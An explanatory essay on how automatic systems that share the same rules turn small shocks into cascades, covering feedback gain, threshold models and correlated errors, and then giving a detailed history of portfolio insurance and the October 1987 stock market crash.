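# Automatic systems with the same rules that turned a disturbance into a collapse, from the 1987 crash to AI agents

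## How a shared automatic rule can enlarge a disturbance

Many automatic systems follow the same rules, so a disturbance that one could absorb can set off all of them together. The main cases run from 1987 to 2025. In the stock market crash of October 1987, funds that used portfolio insurance, a hedging method, sold as prices fell. In August 2003, protective equipment disconnected one power line after another until much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario was dark. Quantitative funds, which trade by computer model, lost heavily at the same time in August 2007, and on 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered within an hour. Solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, have had identical disconnection settings across whole regions, and cryptocurrency exchanges sell customers' collateral automatically when prices fall. A faulty update from the security company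 CrowdStrike stopped Windows computers around the world in July 2024. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power. Most of the rules in these cases were reasonable for a single fund, line or computer, but did harm when many systems followed them at once.

The shock is the first disturbance. It can come from outside the automatic systems, as when bad news lowers a share price, or from one of them, as when a single generator fails. A threshold rule is an instruction to act when a measured quantity crosses a set value. Much protective equipment follows such rules. For example, a relay trips (automatically disconnects) a power line when the current passes a limit.

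A shock can spread among systems that share a rule in two ways, through feedback or through a common trigger. In feedback, each system's response changes a quantity they all respond to, such as a price, frequency or voltage, and so sets off the next response. A common trigger is a single input, such as a faulty file, that makes many identical machines fail at once, even if they cannot affect one another. The CrowdStrike update was a common trigger. In the other cases, the shock spread mainly through feedback, although inverters with the same setting can also drop out together after a single disturbance, before the loss of their output has changed the frequency or voltage.

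### Feedback and gain

Danielsson and Shin (2002) argue in *Endogenous Risk* that feedback requires individuals to react to their surroundings and their reactions to change those surroundings. Their first example is London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that began to sway violently within moments of opening on 10 June 2000. A person walking pushes sideways, alternately left and right, with a force of about 25 newtons, a tenth of the downward force. These pushes should cancel in a crowd walking at random. But when the deck moves, everyone on it shifts their stance at the same moment to keep their balance, and the combined push moves the deck further. In tests after the bridge closed, the sway grew only slightly with up to 156 walkers, but grew sharply when ten more were added.

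Gain is the amount of further movement that one unit of movement causes through the systems' responses. Suppose a shock moves a price by s, and the gain is g. The responses to the shock move the price by a further gs, the responses to that movement add g²s, and so on. When g lies between 0 and 1 the sum is finite:

s + gs + g²s + … = s/(1 − g)

With a gain of 0.5, a shock ends at twice its original size, with 0.9 at ten times, and with 0.99 at a hundred times. At a gain of 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the sum has no limit. A real cascade then runs until no units remain to trip, new buyers arrive, or an exchange halts trading. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that a loop that returns a system's output to its input can dampen as well as amplify. Traders who buy when the price falls contribute negative gain, and at a gain of −0.5 the shock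 ends at two thirds of its original size.

A shared rule can enlarge a disturbance mainly because the gains of separate systems add up. Suppose one fund's selling rule contributes a gain of 0.01. On its own, the fund enlarges a shock by about 1 percent, which nobody would notice. Ninety such funds bring the gain to 0.9, and the same shock ends ten times as large. With a hundred funds, the gain reaches 1 and the shock grows without limit, even though each fund follows the same rule as before and would still look harmless if tested alone. Danielsson and Shin expect little or no feedback when a trader is small relative to the market, or when the active traders hold diverse positions. Bookstaber makes the same distinction in *The Crash of 1987* (2017), based on experience running portfolio insurance programs at Morgan Stanley. One small portfolio can sell on such a rule without straining liquidity,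 which is how much a market can take without a large move in price, but not if everyone in the market does the same. In banking regulation, *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* describes the belief that a system is safe if every institution in it is safe as a fallacy of composition, because prudent behaviour by each institution can amplify a crisis for all.

### Identical and varied thresholds

With threshold rules, the gain depends on how the thresholds are spread. Suppose 100 units each trip when some level reaches 5, and each trip raises the level by 0.1. A shock that takes the level to 6 trips all 100 units, and the level ends at 6 + 100 × 0.1 = 16. A shock that takes the level only to 4.9 trips none.

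If the thresholds instead run from 5 to 24.8 in steps of 0.2, the shock of 6 trips the six units with thresholds from 5 to 6. This raises the level to 6.6, which trips three more units. The level then rises to 6.9 and trips one more, and then to 7.0 and trips another. That last unit raises the level to 7.1, which is below the next threshold of 7.2, so the process stops after eleven units have tripped.

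The gain formula gives nearly the same result. In the varied fleet, each rise of 1 in the level passes five thresholds, and five trips raise the level by 0.5, so the gain is about 0.5. The shock exceeds the lowest threshold by 1, and feedback doubles that excess to 2, which puts the final level at 7. The two results differ by 0.1 because a unit trips either completely or not at all. In the uniform fleet, the gain is zero until the level reaches 5, when the entire response occurs at once, so an operator who had seen only shocks below 5 would have measured no gain.

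Variety also has a drawback. The average threshold in the varied fleet is 14.9, so a fleet with every threshold at 15 is a fairer comparison than one with every threshold at 5.

| Shock | All thresholds at 5 | All thresholds at 15 | Thresholds from 5 to 24.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 trip, level 16 | none trip, level 6 | 11 trip, level 7.1 |
| 12 | 100 trip, level 22 | none trip, level 12 | 71 trip, level 19.1 |
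| 15 | 100 trip, level 25 | 100 trip, level 25 | 100 trip, level 25 |

At a shock of 12, the uniform fleet, whose units all trip at 15, loses nothing. The varied fleet loses 71 units, because its most sensitive units trip first and raise the level enough to trip others. With these numbers, the varied fleet never does better than the uniform one. Variety helps only when the shock passes the common threshold and each trip in the varied fleet causes few enough others for the cascade to stop. If each trip raised the level by 0.02 instead of 0.1, a shock of 16 would still trip all 100 units of the uniform fleet, but only 62 of the varied one.

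Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, studied a random version of this example as a model of blackouts. Their system has n components, whose starting loads fall at random within a range. Each component that fails adds a fixed load P to the others. The expected number of further failures per failure, which serves as the gain g, is nP divided by the width of the range. For the varied fleet above, it is 100 × 0.1 / 19.8, or about 0.5. If the initial disturbance causes θ failures on average and the gain is below 1, the expected total is θ/(1 − g), the same formula as before. In a system of 1,000 components, the chance that all of them failed was 0.003 at a gain of 1 and 0.798 at a gain of 2, with an initial disturbance that grew in step with the gain. Because n multiplies P, many weak links can be as dangerous as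 a few strong ones. Dobson and colleagues propose that operators hold the gain below a chosen limit under 1, which on a power grid means carrying less power all the time.

More variety can even start a cascade that a more uniform population would have avoided. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first rioter brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and everyone ends up rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the riot stops at one person. Granovetter then gave the thresholds a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 25. As the standard deviation rose towards about 12.2, the number of rioters gradually increased to six. Just past that point it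 jumped to nearly 100, because the wider spread included enough people with low thresholds to bring in the rest.

These sharp jumps occur partly because the people in the model follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the same model's outcome less sensitive to the exact thresholds, and so more predictable. Automatic systems have little of that randomness unless a designer adds it. Even a small average cascade size can be misleading. *Explicit size distributions of failure cascades redefine systemic risk on finite networks* (2018) found conditions in which cascades in a network of limited size were either small or very large, with little in between.

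### Common triggers

Nuclear engineers have long planned for failures with a common trigger, which they call common-cause failures. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, which requires that two or more components fail or become defective from a single shared cause, close enough together in time that the system might not perform its task. The definition doesn't require the components to affect one another.

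A common trigger weakens redundancy, the practice of installing spare units in case one fails. If two units each fail independently on 1 occasion in 1,000, both fail together on 1 occasion in a million. But if a flaw in their shared software stops both on 1 occasion in 10,000, they fail together about a hundred times as often, and adding a third identical unit would not prevent this. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), on the control systems of nuclear plants, states that diversity among the units reduces such failures but never removes them completely.

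Feedback and common triggers can also combine. *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures* (Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche, 2008) distinguishes cascading failures, in which a failure in one network causes failures in another, from common-cause failures, which affect several networks at once. It notes that a common cause can start a cascade. A faulty file that stopped the controllers of many power stations would be a common trigger for the controllers and a shock to the grid. Researchers in finance similarly distinguish contagion, in which distress passes from one institution to the next, from common exposure, in which one shock hits many institutions together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) adds a third channel from the finance literature, in which borrowing or crowded positions build up over time and then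 unwind abruptly.

### Correlation and the effective number of units

Correlation measures how much systems act, or err, in the same way at the same time, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Having many systems is reassuring only when their correlation is low. If ten forecasters err independently, their mistakes partly cancel in the average, and with a thousand they cancel almost entirely.

Suppose that each of N systems makes an error with variance v, the average squared distance of the error from its mean, and that every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their sum contains N terms of size v, one for each system, and N(N − 1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

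(1 − r)v/N + rv

As N grows, the term (1 − r)v/N shrinks but rv stays the same. When r is positive, each error behaves as if it had a private part with variance (1 − r)v and a shared part with variance rv. Averaging cancels the private parts, but the shared part is the same in every system, so averaging leaves it unchanged. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) traces this floor on the variance to portfolio theory, where it limits how much risk an investor can remove by holding shares in more companies.

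The effective number of independent units is the number of unrelated systems whose average would be equally reliable. An average of M unrelated errors has variance v/M. Setting that equal to the variance above and solving for M gives

N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

For ten systems with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. For a thousand systems with the same correlation, it is just under 2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves that for any positive r, the effective number can never exceed 1/r. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that when the correlations differ, r can be their average over all pairs, provided the errors have the same variance. It credits the underlying idea to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who in 1965 described how similar respondents reduce the information in a sample.

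Disease forecasting shows how much correlated errors can reduce the benefit of averaging models. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), an average of many forecasting models had 34 percent less error than the reference forecast, while the best single model had 33 percent less. If the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, the average would have had 97 percent less error. The gap between 34 and 97 percent is due partly to bias as well as correlation.

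Voting has the same limit. Suppose that each voter is wrong 20 percent of the time, and errs when the sum of a shared influence and a private one passes a certain point. If these sums have a correlation of 0.5 between voters, the majority of an unlimited number of voters would still be wrong about 12 percent of the time, according to the formula in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* With no correlation, the majority's error would be zero.

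The combined effect of systems acting on a market or a grid also depends on how correlated their actions are. Suppose 100 traders each buy or sell one share at random. If their choices are unrelated, the net order has a standard deviation of 10 shares, since most trades offset one another. If the correlation between any two traders' choices is 0.5, the standard deviation rises to about 71 shares, and at a correlation of 1 it is 100. Feedback starts from this net order because it moves the price.

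*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how the two might occur together in a market of AI agents, which are systems built on a learned model that choose and carry out actions over several steps. In its hypothetical example, many agents shop for insurance or energy for their users. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a large share of the agents switch to it at the same time. The seller raises its price in response to the surge in demand, so the agents all leave for the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too.

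## Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a trading rule meant to give pension funds and other large investors most of the gains from owning stocks while limiting their losses. In February 1981, Berkeley finance professors Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein and their marketing partner, John O'Brien, opened a firm to sell it. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), they began with a $500,000 test portfolio, and that June Honeywell and Gates each gave them $10 million of pension assets to manage. In an advertisement quoted by Bruce Jacobs, a critic of the method, the firm wrote that its product "assures a minimum required portfolio return".

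Other firms copied the method. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the banker Nicholas Brady, investigated the crash and reported that the method covered $60 billion to $90 billion of stocks by October 1987, after growing more than fourfold that year. Pension funds that adopted it typically put more money into stocks because they expected to be able to sell quickly if prices fell.

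### Copying a put option by trading

A put option is the right to sell something at a set price by a set date. A fund that owns stocks and a put on them keeps any gains, and if the stocks fall below the set price, it can still sell them at that price. Peter Fortune, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, explains that puts on a whole portfolio were generally unavailable and a dealer might charge too much for a custom-made one. Portfolio insurance was a way to get the same result by trading stocks and cash.

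The method comes from *Replicating Options with Positions in Stock and Cash* (Rubinstein and Leland, 1981). When a stock rises by a dollar, a call option on it (the right to buy) gains less than a dollar. If the call gains 60 cents, an investor can copy it by holding 0.6 of a share, bought partly with borrowed money. The 0.6 is the slope of the call's price plotted against the stock's price. It changes as the stock moves, so the investor has to keep trading. Owning a stock and a put gives the same final payoff as owning a call and enough safe government bills to cover the floor, so an insured fund can use the same slope to work out how much stock to hold.

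In the standard option formula, a fund holds N(d₁) units of a stock index for each unit it insures, and keeps the rest of its money in bills:

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

Here S is the current level of the index, K is the insured level, r is the yearly interest rate on bills and T is the time left in years. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of the index's yearly returns. N(d₁) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below d₁, so it lies between 0 and 1.

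Suppose the index and the insured level are both 100, the interest rate is 5 percent, volatility is 20 percent and a year remains. Then d₁ is 0.35 and the fund holds 0.64 units. If the index suddenly drops to 90, the required holding falls to 0.43 units, and the fund must sell about a third of its stock. With only three months left, the same drop would reduce the holding from 0.57 to 0.19, a cut of two thirds. Bookstaber recalls that on the day of the crash, the required hedges grew faster as the falling market brought his clients' portfolios closer to their floors.

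Portfolio insurance also had a hidden cost. In Fortune's example, a fund wants to keep every gain from $100 million of stocks over ten trading periods and never finish below $100 million. To follow the rule, it would have to start with $103.86 million. The extra $3.86 million is what the put would have cost, and a fund without that extra money must accept a lower floor and smaller gains.

Perold and Sharpe (1995), in *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation*, an article first published in 1988, describe a simpler version, the constant-proportion rule:

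money in stocks = m × (total value − floor)

A fund worth 100 with a floor of 80 and a multiplier m of 4 is 20 above its floor, so it holds 4 times that, or 80, in stocks and the other 20 in bills. If stocks fall by 10 percent, its stocks are worth 72 and the whole fund 92. The fund is now 12 above its floor, so its target for stocks drops to 48 and it must sell 24. The floor holds unless the market falls by more than 1/m, here 25 percent, before the fund can trade. If the market returns to its starting level after the sale, the fund recovers only to 97.3, because it sold stocks at the lower price.

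A fund that keeps 60 percent of its money in stocks buys more when prices fall. After the same 10 percent fall, a fund that began with 100 has 54 in stocks out of 94, and buys another 2.40 to get back to 60 percent. Ten such funds would together buy what one insured fund of the same size has to sell. Perold and Sharpe warned that if more investors adopted insurance, markets would become more volatile, because too few buyers would remain in a falling market.

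Under the typical insurance model, a fund had to sell more than 20 percent of its portfolio after a 10 percent fall in stock prices. With $60 billion of stocks insured, such a fall would lead to sales of more than $12 billion. If those sales lowered prices by a further 5 percent, the feedback gain from insurance alone would be 0.5, meaning that each fall would cause another half as large. Economists still disagree about how much the sales lowered prices, and therefore about whether the sales were large enough to cause the crash.

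### Index futures and index arbitrage

Most portfolio insurers sold stock index futures rather than their clients' stocks. These contracts fix a price now for the value of an index on a later date. When stocks fall, a fund that has sold futures offsets its losses on the stocks with gains on the futures, so the effect is much the same as selling the stocks. Futures were cheaper and quicker to trade than hundreds of separate stocks. Several large insurers also had no authority to trade their clients' stocks.

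Futures traded in Chicago and most large companies' stocks in New York, but a strategy called index arbitrage tied the two prices together. Suppose the stocks in an index are worth 300 and the futures should cost the same, leaving aside interest and dividends. If insurers' sales push the futures down to 297, an arbitrageur can buy them and sell the stocks at 300. The two prices must meet when the contract expires, so the arbitrageur earns 3 whichever way the market moves. These trades raise futures prices and lower stock prices. The selling in Chicago therefore spread to the New York Stock Exchange, where arbitrageurs sent their orders through an automated system called DOT.

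According to the task force, the insurers had come to see the futures market as a separate source of liquidity, large enough for them to sell huge positions quickly without moving prices much. But once dealers and speculators in Chicago had bought all they were willing to hold, the insurers needed investors in New York to buy the rest.

### 14 to 16 October: the backlog

On 12 October 1987, a week before the crash, the Wall Street Journal reported concerns that in a falling market, portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks" (cited in Carlson, 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, Federal Reserve).

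Two days later, on the morning of Wednesday 14 October, the government announced a trade deficit for August about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, and interest rates rose. Also that morning, investors learned of a bill in Congress to end tax benefits for financing takeovers, and sold shares in companies that had seemed likely targets. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 44 points in the first half hour. It lost another 45 between 12:15 and 1:15 p.m., mainly because portfolio insurers sold futures and arbitrageurs bought them while selling shares in New York. Arbitrage made up almost a quarter of the stock exchange's volume in that hour.

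Constan, who served on the task force's staff, recalls in *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that the records of index futures trades named the client behind each one, so the task force could follow the selling in detail. The published figures show that portfolio insurers' sales grew each day up to Monday and fell on Tuesday.

| Day | Change in the Dow (points) | Futures sold by insurers ($ million) | Insurers' share of futures sales, market makers excluded | Stocks sold by insurers ($ million) |
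|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | −95 | 534 | 14% | not given |
| Thursday 15 October | −57 | 968 | 19% | 257 |
| Friday 16 October | −108 | 2,123 | 26% | 566 |
| Monday 19 October | −508 | 4,037 | 43% | 1,748 |
| Tuesday 20 October | +102 | 2,818 | 38% | 698 |

The percentages cover only sales that the staff could match to a type of seller, which made up 78 percent of the total on Monday. If all the unmatched sales that day came from investors other than portfolio insurers and market makers, the portfolio insurers' share would be 30 percent rather than 43.

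By Friday evening the S&P 500 had fallen more than 9 percent in a week, and portfolio insurers were far behind on their selling. They ran their models only periodically and traded in batches, and Friday's record drop caught some of them unprepared. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms calculated that the models had by then required at least $12 billion of sales, while the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. In an extreme case, an adviser told a client over the weekend to sell 70 percent of its remaining stocks on Monday. A few mutual funds had a similar backlog because customers had withdrawn money faster than the funds sold stocks.

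The insurers' rules were well known, so other traders who knew roughly how much money was insured could estimate how much the insurers still had to sell. Some hedge funds, investment banks and even pension funds sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices after the insurers had sold. On Friday, traders of this kind sold $1.4 billion of stocks and bought $1.1 billion. Their sales strengthened the feedback, because a fall in price now set off selling not only by the insurers but also by traders who did not use the insurers' rules.

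### Monday 19 October

Futures opened sharply lower on Monday, and in the first half hour a few portfolio insurers sold contracts equivalent to almost $400 million of stocks. In New York, each stock had a specialist, a dealer responsible for keeping trading in it orderly. Many specialists faced so many more sellers than buyers that they delayed opening their stocks. At 10 a.m., 95 stocks that made up 30 percent of the S&P 500's value had still not opened.

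The published index still used Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not yet opened, so it was too high and made futures look much cheaper than the stocks when they were not. Arbitrageurs placed orders to sell stock at whatever price they could get, planning to buy futures afterwards. When the stocks opened, the arbitrageurs found they had sold for much less than they expected. From about 10:50 they rushed to buy futures before prices rose, which caused a rally that lasted about an hour.

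New sales by portfolio insurers ended the rally. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m. they sold $1.3 billion of futures and about $900 million of stocks, and the Dow fell by almost 9 percent. One institution had begun selling stocks directly that morning because it doubted that the futures market could absorb all it had to sell. By 2 p.m. it had sold just under $1.1 billion in thirteen blocks. Shortly after 1 p.m., reports spread that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, was open to discussing a brief halt in trading. Some traders then sold because they feared they would be unable to sell during a halt.

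The market also lost buyers as it fell. Bookstaber describes a client in Boston who had planned to buy more IBM shares and would have done so if the price had been down by a point or less. But it was falling so fast that the client's firm stopped all trades until its managers could meet. The insurers' computers could produce another sell order from the latest price alone, while investors like this client needed time to decide whether the fall reflected bad news.

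After about 2 p.m., delays in the DOT system made arbitrage too risky for many traders. This briefly eased the selling of stocks, and the Dow recovered to 2,000. But arbitrageurs had also been the main buyers of futures. Without them, futures fell about 20 index points below the stocks, and investors took this as a sign that stocks would fall further. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes. By the close, the main stock indices had fallen between 18 and 23 percent, and S&P 500 futures had fallen 29 percent.

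A few firms accounted for much of the selling. Three portfolio insurers sold $2.8 billion of futures, and programs run for three insurers sold just under $2 billion of stocks. The task force still described Monday's sales as a small fraction of what the models required.

### Margin calls and the recovery

The fall then threatened the payment system. Futures traders must keep margin, a deposit against losses, and add to it when prices move against them. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's clearinghouse collects from traders who have lost and pays those who have gained. Its margin calls, which require members to add to their deposits, were about ten times their average size. Carlson explains that the clearinghouse collected first and paid later. A firm whose gains on one contract matched its losses on another still had to find cash for the losses while it waited for the gains. On Monday, securities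 firms had to deposit $3 billion with the futures and options clearinghouses.

Some customers with options could not meet their margin calls. Their brokers were then supposed to close out their positions. In such a forced liquidation, a broker or lender sells a trader's assets because they no longer cover the required security. These sales probably lowered prices further, so margin calls formed a second feedback loop alongside portfolio insurance.

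The firms that could pay did so largely with bank loans, and banks were unsure which borrowers would survive. On Tuesday morning, before the stock market opened, the Federal Reserve announced its "readiness to serve as a source of liquidity". It supplied money to the banking system, and the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight fell from more than 7.5 percent to about 7 percent. New York Fed officials also called the heads of the city's large banks and urged them to keep lending. The chairman of Citicorp reportedly said that after such a call, his bank's lending to securities firms, usually between $200 million and $400 million, rose to $1.4 billion that day.

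The Fed kept credit flowing, but the selling continued. The Dow rose by almost 200 points in the first hour on Tuesday. At 10 a.m., selling by portfolio insurers and other traders again overwhelmed the buyers of futures, and futures prices fell 27 percent by 12:15 p.m. Arbitrage could do little to support them, because the stock exchange had barred securities firms from using DOT for arbitrage on their own account. At their lowest, futures implied a Dow of about 1,400, more than 300 points below Monday's close. Two firms waited until after 3 p.m. for $1.5 billion that the Chicago clearinghouse owed them, and false rumours that the clearinghouse was insolvent kept other buyers away.

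At 12:15 the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading for 50 minutes. With most portfolio insurers unable to sell, the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 of them in the half hour after futures reopened. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms attributed the market's eventual recovery to increased demand from companies that promised to buy back their own shares. Some had announced buybacks since Monday afternoon, and many of the largest companies joined them on Tuesday. By that evening the promised buybacks totaled more than $6 billion, and the Dow had closed up 102 points.

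The insurance only partly worked. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, wrote that the method required low trading costs and prices that moved without large jumps, and that neither condition held on 19 October. At Morgan Stanley, Bookstaber found that the gap between the buying and selling prices of S&P futures had grown to about twenty times its usual size, so each adjustment was expensive, while waiting left the client exposed. Over the five days, insurers' recorded sales were just under $14 billion, while the task force estimated that their formulas required $20 billion to $30 billion. According to Rubinstein, most programs still kept their clients above the promised minimum, though many did worse than expected. He thought the results depended less on how much a program traded during the crash than on how large its hedge was when the crash began.

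## The argument over how much portfolio insurance caused

Leland and Rubinstein, whose firm had introduced portfolio insurance, argued after the crash that the insurers had sold far too little to cause it. On 19 October insurers sold about 0.2 percent of the value of US stocks. If those sales alone had lowered prices by 20 percent, the elasticity of demand for stocks would be only 0.01, meaning that investors would increase their holdings by 0.01 percent when the price fell by 1 percent. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, quote this argument and describe the conventional view behind it. Studies of share offerings, and of companies that joined or left the S&P 500, had found elasticities of 1 or more, so selling 1 percent of a company's shares should lower the price by at most 1 percent.

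The economist Merton Miller made the same argument in 1991, writing that no study supported the idea that prices had to fall by about 30 percent for the market to absorb sales of 1 or 2 percent. In 1989 Brennan and Schwartz calculated from a model of competitive markets that the insurers' effect was about a hundredth of the actual fall. Rubinstein estimated that insurance made up perhaps 12 percent of the dollar change in net sold positions on 19 October. He thought it an unlikely cause compared with the trade and budget deficits, the falling dollar and doubts about the trading system itself.

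Stocks also crashed in countries without portfolio insurance. *The International Crash of October 1987* (Roll, 1988) compared 23 national markets, 19 of which fell by more than 20 percent that month. Measured in local currency, the US fall was the fifth smallest. Asian markets other than Japan's fell sharply before the American market did on 19 October, and Japan's fell afterward. Countries with computer-directed trading had smaller falls on average. The best predictor of a country's fall was its beta, the amount its market usually moved when world stock prices moved by 1 percent.

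Roll's comparison is strong evidence against any purely American explanation. But beta predicts only how far each country's market will drop in a worldwide fall, not what started the fall. Many of these markets had also fallen late in the previous week, when American portfolio insurers were already selling, so investors abroad may have been reacting in part to New York.

### The regulators and the investors

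Official investigators disagreed as well. The task force gave portfolio insurers a leading part in the crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that futures trading was "a significant factor in accelerating and exacerbating the declines", though not the "sole cause". Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the futures regulator, rejected what they called the cascade theory, in which insurers' futures sales and index arbitrage reinforce each other.

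The CFTC's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) compared trades with prices through each day. On 19 October, arbitrageurs sold about 38 million shares, only 6 percent of New York Stock Exchange volume. Portfolio insurers and other hedgers sold futures all day, but their heaviest selling did not coincide with the weakest prices. The CFTC staff reasoned that if mechanical selling had pushed prices too low, prices should have recovered once it stopped. But on 26 October the Dow fell 157 points with no reported arbitrage, and closed only 55 points above its 19 October close. The staff blamed the crash on "a massive change in investors' perceptions".

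The evidence on timing is weaker than it looks, because some traders sold ahead of the insurers. The staff also counted nearly 52 million shares sold on Monday through programs unrelated to futures, and treated those sales as separate from the supposed cascade. But insurers sold about $1.75 billion of stocks directly that day, or roughly 50 million shares at the day's average price of about $35, so they may have made many of those sales.

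Fortune's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) concludes that the futures market worked correctly and that the stock market failed, partly because its out-of-date prices misled investors. Wigmore's *Revisiting the October 1987 Crash* (1998) attributes the crash to panic selling that had several causes, including high share prices and rising interest rates, but adds that portfolio insurance overwhelmed the stock exchange's specialists.

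Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, surveyed investors right after the crash. Most said they had reacted more to the crash than to outside news. The task force had named the anti-takeover bill as one of two triggers, but none of the 605 individuals and only three of the 284 institutions mentioned it. In the days before the 1987 crash, about a third of individuals and half of institutions had thought or talked about the crash of 1929.

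Among the institutions, 10.2 percent had some policy of selling after prices fell, but only 5.5 percent used portfolio insurance. In *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors*, Shiller (1988) therefore regarded portfolio insurance as a formal version of an old habit, and thought that many of its users might have sold anyway. His percentages are shares of investors rather than of money, so they cannot show how much each group sold. They suggest that falling prices also led many investors who did not use portfolio insurance to sell.

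### Selling that buyers could not see coming

Two theories explain how modest sales could have had a large effect. Sanford Grossman, then at Princeton, set out one of them in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* (1987), which he prepared for a conference that June, four months before the crash. He argued that real put options give other traders information they don't get when funds copy puts by trading. When many funds want protection, they bid up the price of puts. Traders who might buy stocks in a fall can see from that price how much selling to expect, and keep money ready. A fund that copies a put gives no such sign until it begins to sell. It also cannot know what its protection will cost, since that depends on how many other funds have the same plan.

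Suppose portfolio insurers are equally likely to sell $10 billion of stocks or none. Buyers who knew in advance how much the insurers would sell would keep exactly that much money available. Without knowing, they might keep $5 billion, which would go unused if the insurers sold nothing and would cover only half the sales if the insurers sold $10 billion.

Grossman noted that buyers could learn from price movements if the use of portfolio insurance grew slowly, but in 1987 it grew very quickly. He did not predict a crash, and wrote that the problem "may not now exist, and may never exist". His theory implies that prices recover once buyers free money from other investments, which fits poorly with the level of the Dow a week after the crash.

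### Selling mistaken for bad news

Leland later helped develop a theory in which small sales could cause a crash after all. He and Rubinstein had already conceded in *Comments on the Market Crash* (1988) that if a few large traders were responsible, economists would have to reject the standard model. *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) replaced it with a model in which traders learn from prices. Each trader has only partial information about what stocks are worth. A fall in price makes stocks cheaper, but it may also mean that others sold because they know something bad. Traders who cannot tell mechanical selling from informed selling therefore buy little when prices fall.

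A simple example shows how this can make a price jump. Suppose insurers hold 10 of 100 units of stock until the price falls to 95. They then sell one unit for each further point it falls, and have none left at 85. Other investors, wary of bad news, want only half a unit more for each point the price falls.

| Price | Units other investors want | Units insurers want | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
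| 95 | 92.5 | 10 | 102.5 |
| 90 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| 85 | 97.5 | 0 | 97.5 |
| 80 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 75 | 102.5 | 0 | 102.5 |

Total demand normally rises as the price falls. Here it rises until the price reaches 95, falls between 95 and 85, and then rises again, so the demand curve folds back on itself. Suppose bad news makes other investors want 2.5 fewer units at every price. The price drops from 100 to 95, where total demand is again 100. With slightly worse news, demand is below 100 at every price from 95 down to about 75, so the price drops by 20 points at once. The gain between 95 and 85 is 2, because a one-point fall makes insurers sell one unit, and the price must fall two more points before other investors will buy it.

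If good news then exactly cancels the bad, the price rises only from 75 to 80, not back to 100, because insurers buy nothing until it passes 85. Krause's *Hedging and market crashes* makes this point with a similar diagram. The theory therefore predicts the lack of recovery that the futures regulator's staff took as evidence against mechanical selling.

If other investors knew that the insurers' sales were mechanical, they might buy four units for each point the price fell, instead of half a unit. The gain would then be 0.25, and total demand would never fold. Even if insurers sold all 10 units, the price would fall only 2.5 points further. In Gennotte and Leland's model, even a small group of traders who know about the mechanical selling can absorb much of it.

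Jacobs (1997), in *Capital Ideas and Market Realities*, describes a model in which prices can fall by 30 percent if funds insure 5 percent of the market and nobody else knows of their plans. If everyone knows, the fall is 1 percent. The funds would sell only part of the stock they insure. Under the typical rule, funds with 5 percent of the market would sell about 1 percent of the market after a 10 percent fall in prices, which is within the range Miller considered too small to matter. In October 1987 insurance covered roughly 3 to 4 percent of the value of stocks on the New York exchange, somewhat less than in the model. The 30 percent figure depends on the model's assumptions about what traders know, so it shows that such a crash is possible but doesn't measure what happened in 1987.

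The model also describes a single moment, whereas traders who expected a sudden drop would probably sell before it, which could make the decline more gradual. *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987* (Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer, 1992) proposes that misunderstanding also affected prices before October, because traders mistook insurers' purchases in the rising market for informed buying. On this account, prices rose too high, then fell when traders learned how much insurance there was.

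Both theories imply that insurers should announce their sales in advance. An insurer sells because of a formula, not private information, so it has little reason to hide its plans. Before the crash, the broker Kidder Peabody was already announcing some orders for Leland and Rubinstein's firm, a practice called sunshine trading. Exchange rules against prearranged trades limited it. Grossman suggested that exchanges publish the total orders waiting at each price, so buyers could see heavy selling ahead and raise money.

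Critics replied that announcements would help front-runners, such as the traders who had sold ahead of the insurers during the crash week. The effect of an announcement depends on whether it attracts more buyers than front-runners. In a model by Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), larger announced orders attracted more speculators to trade against them. Cespa and Vives (2025) find in their model that traders as a whole gain when they can see more of each other's orders.

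### Measuring the sales in business time

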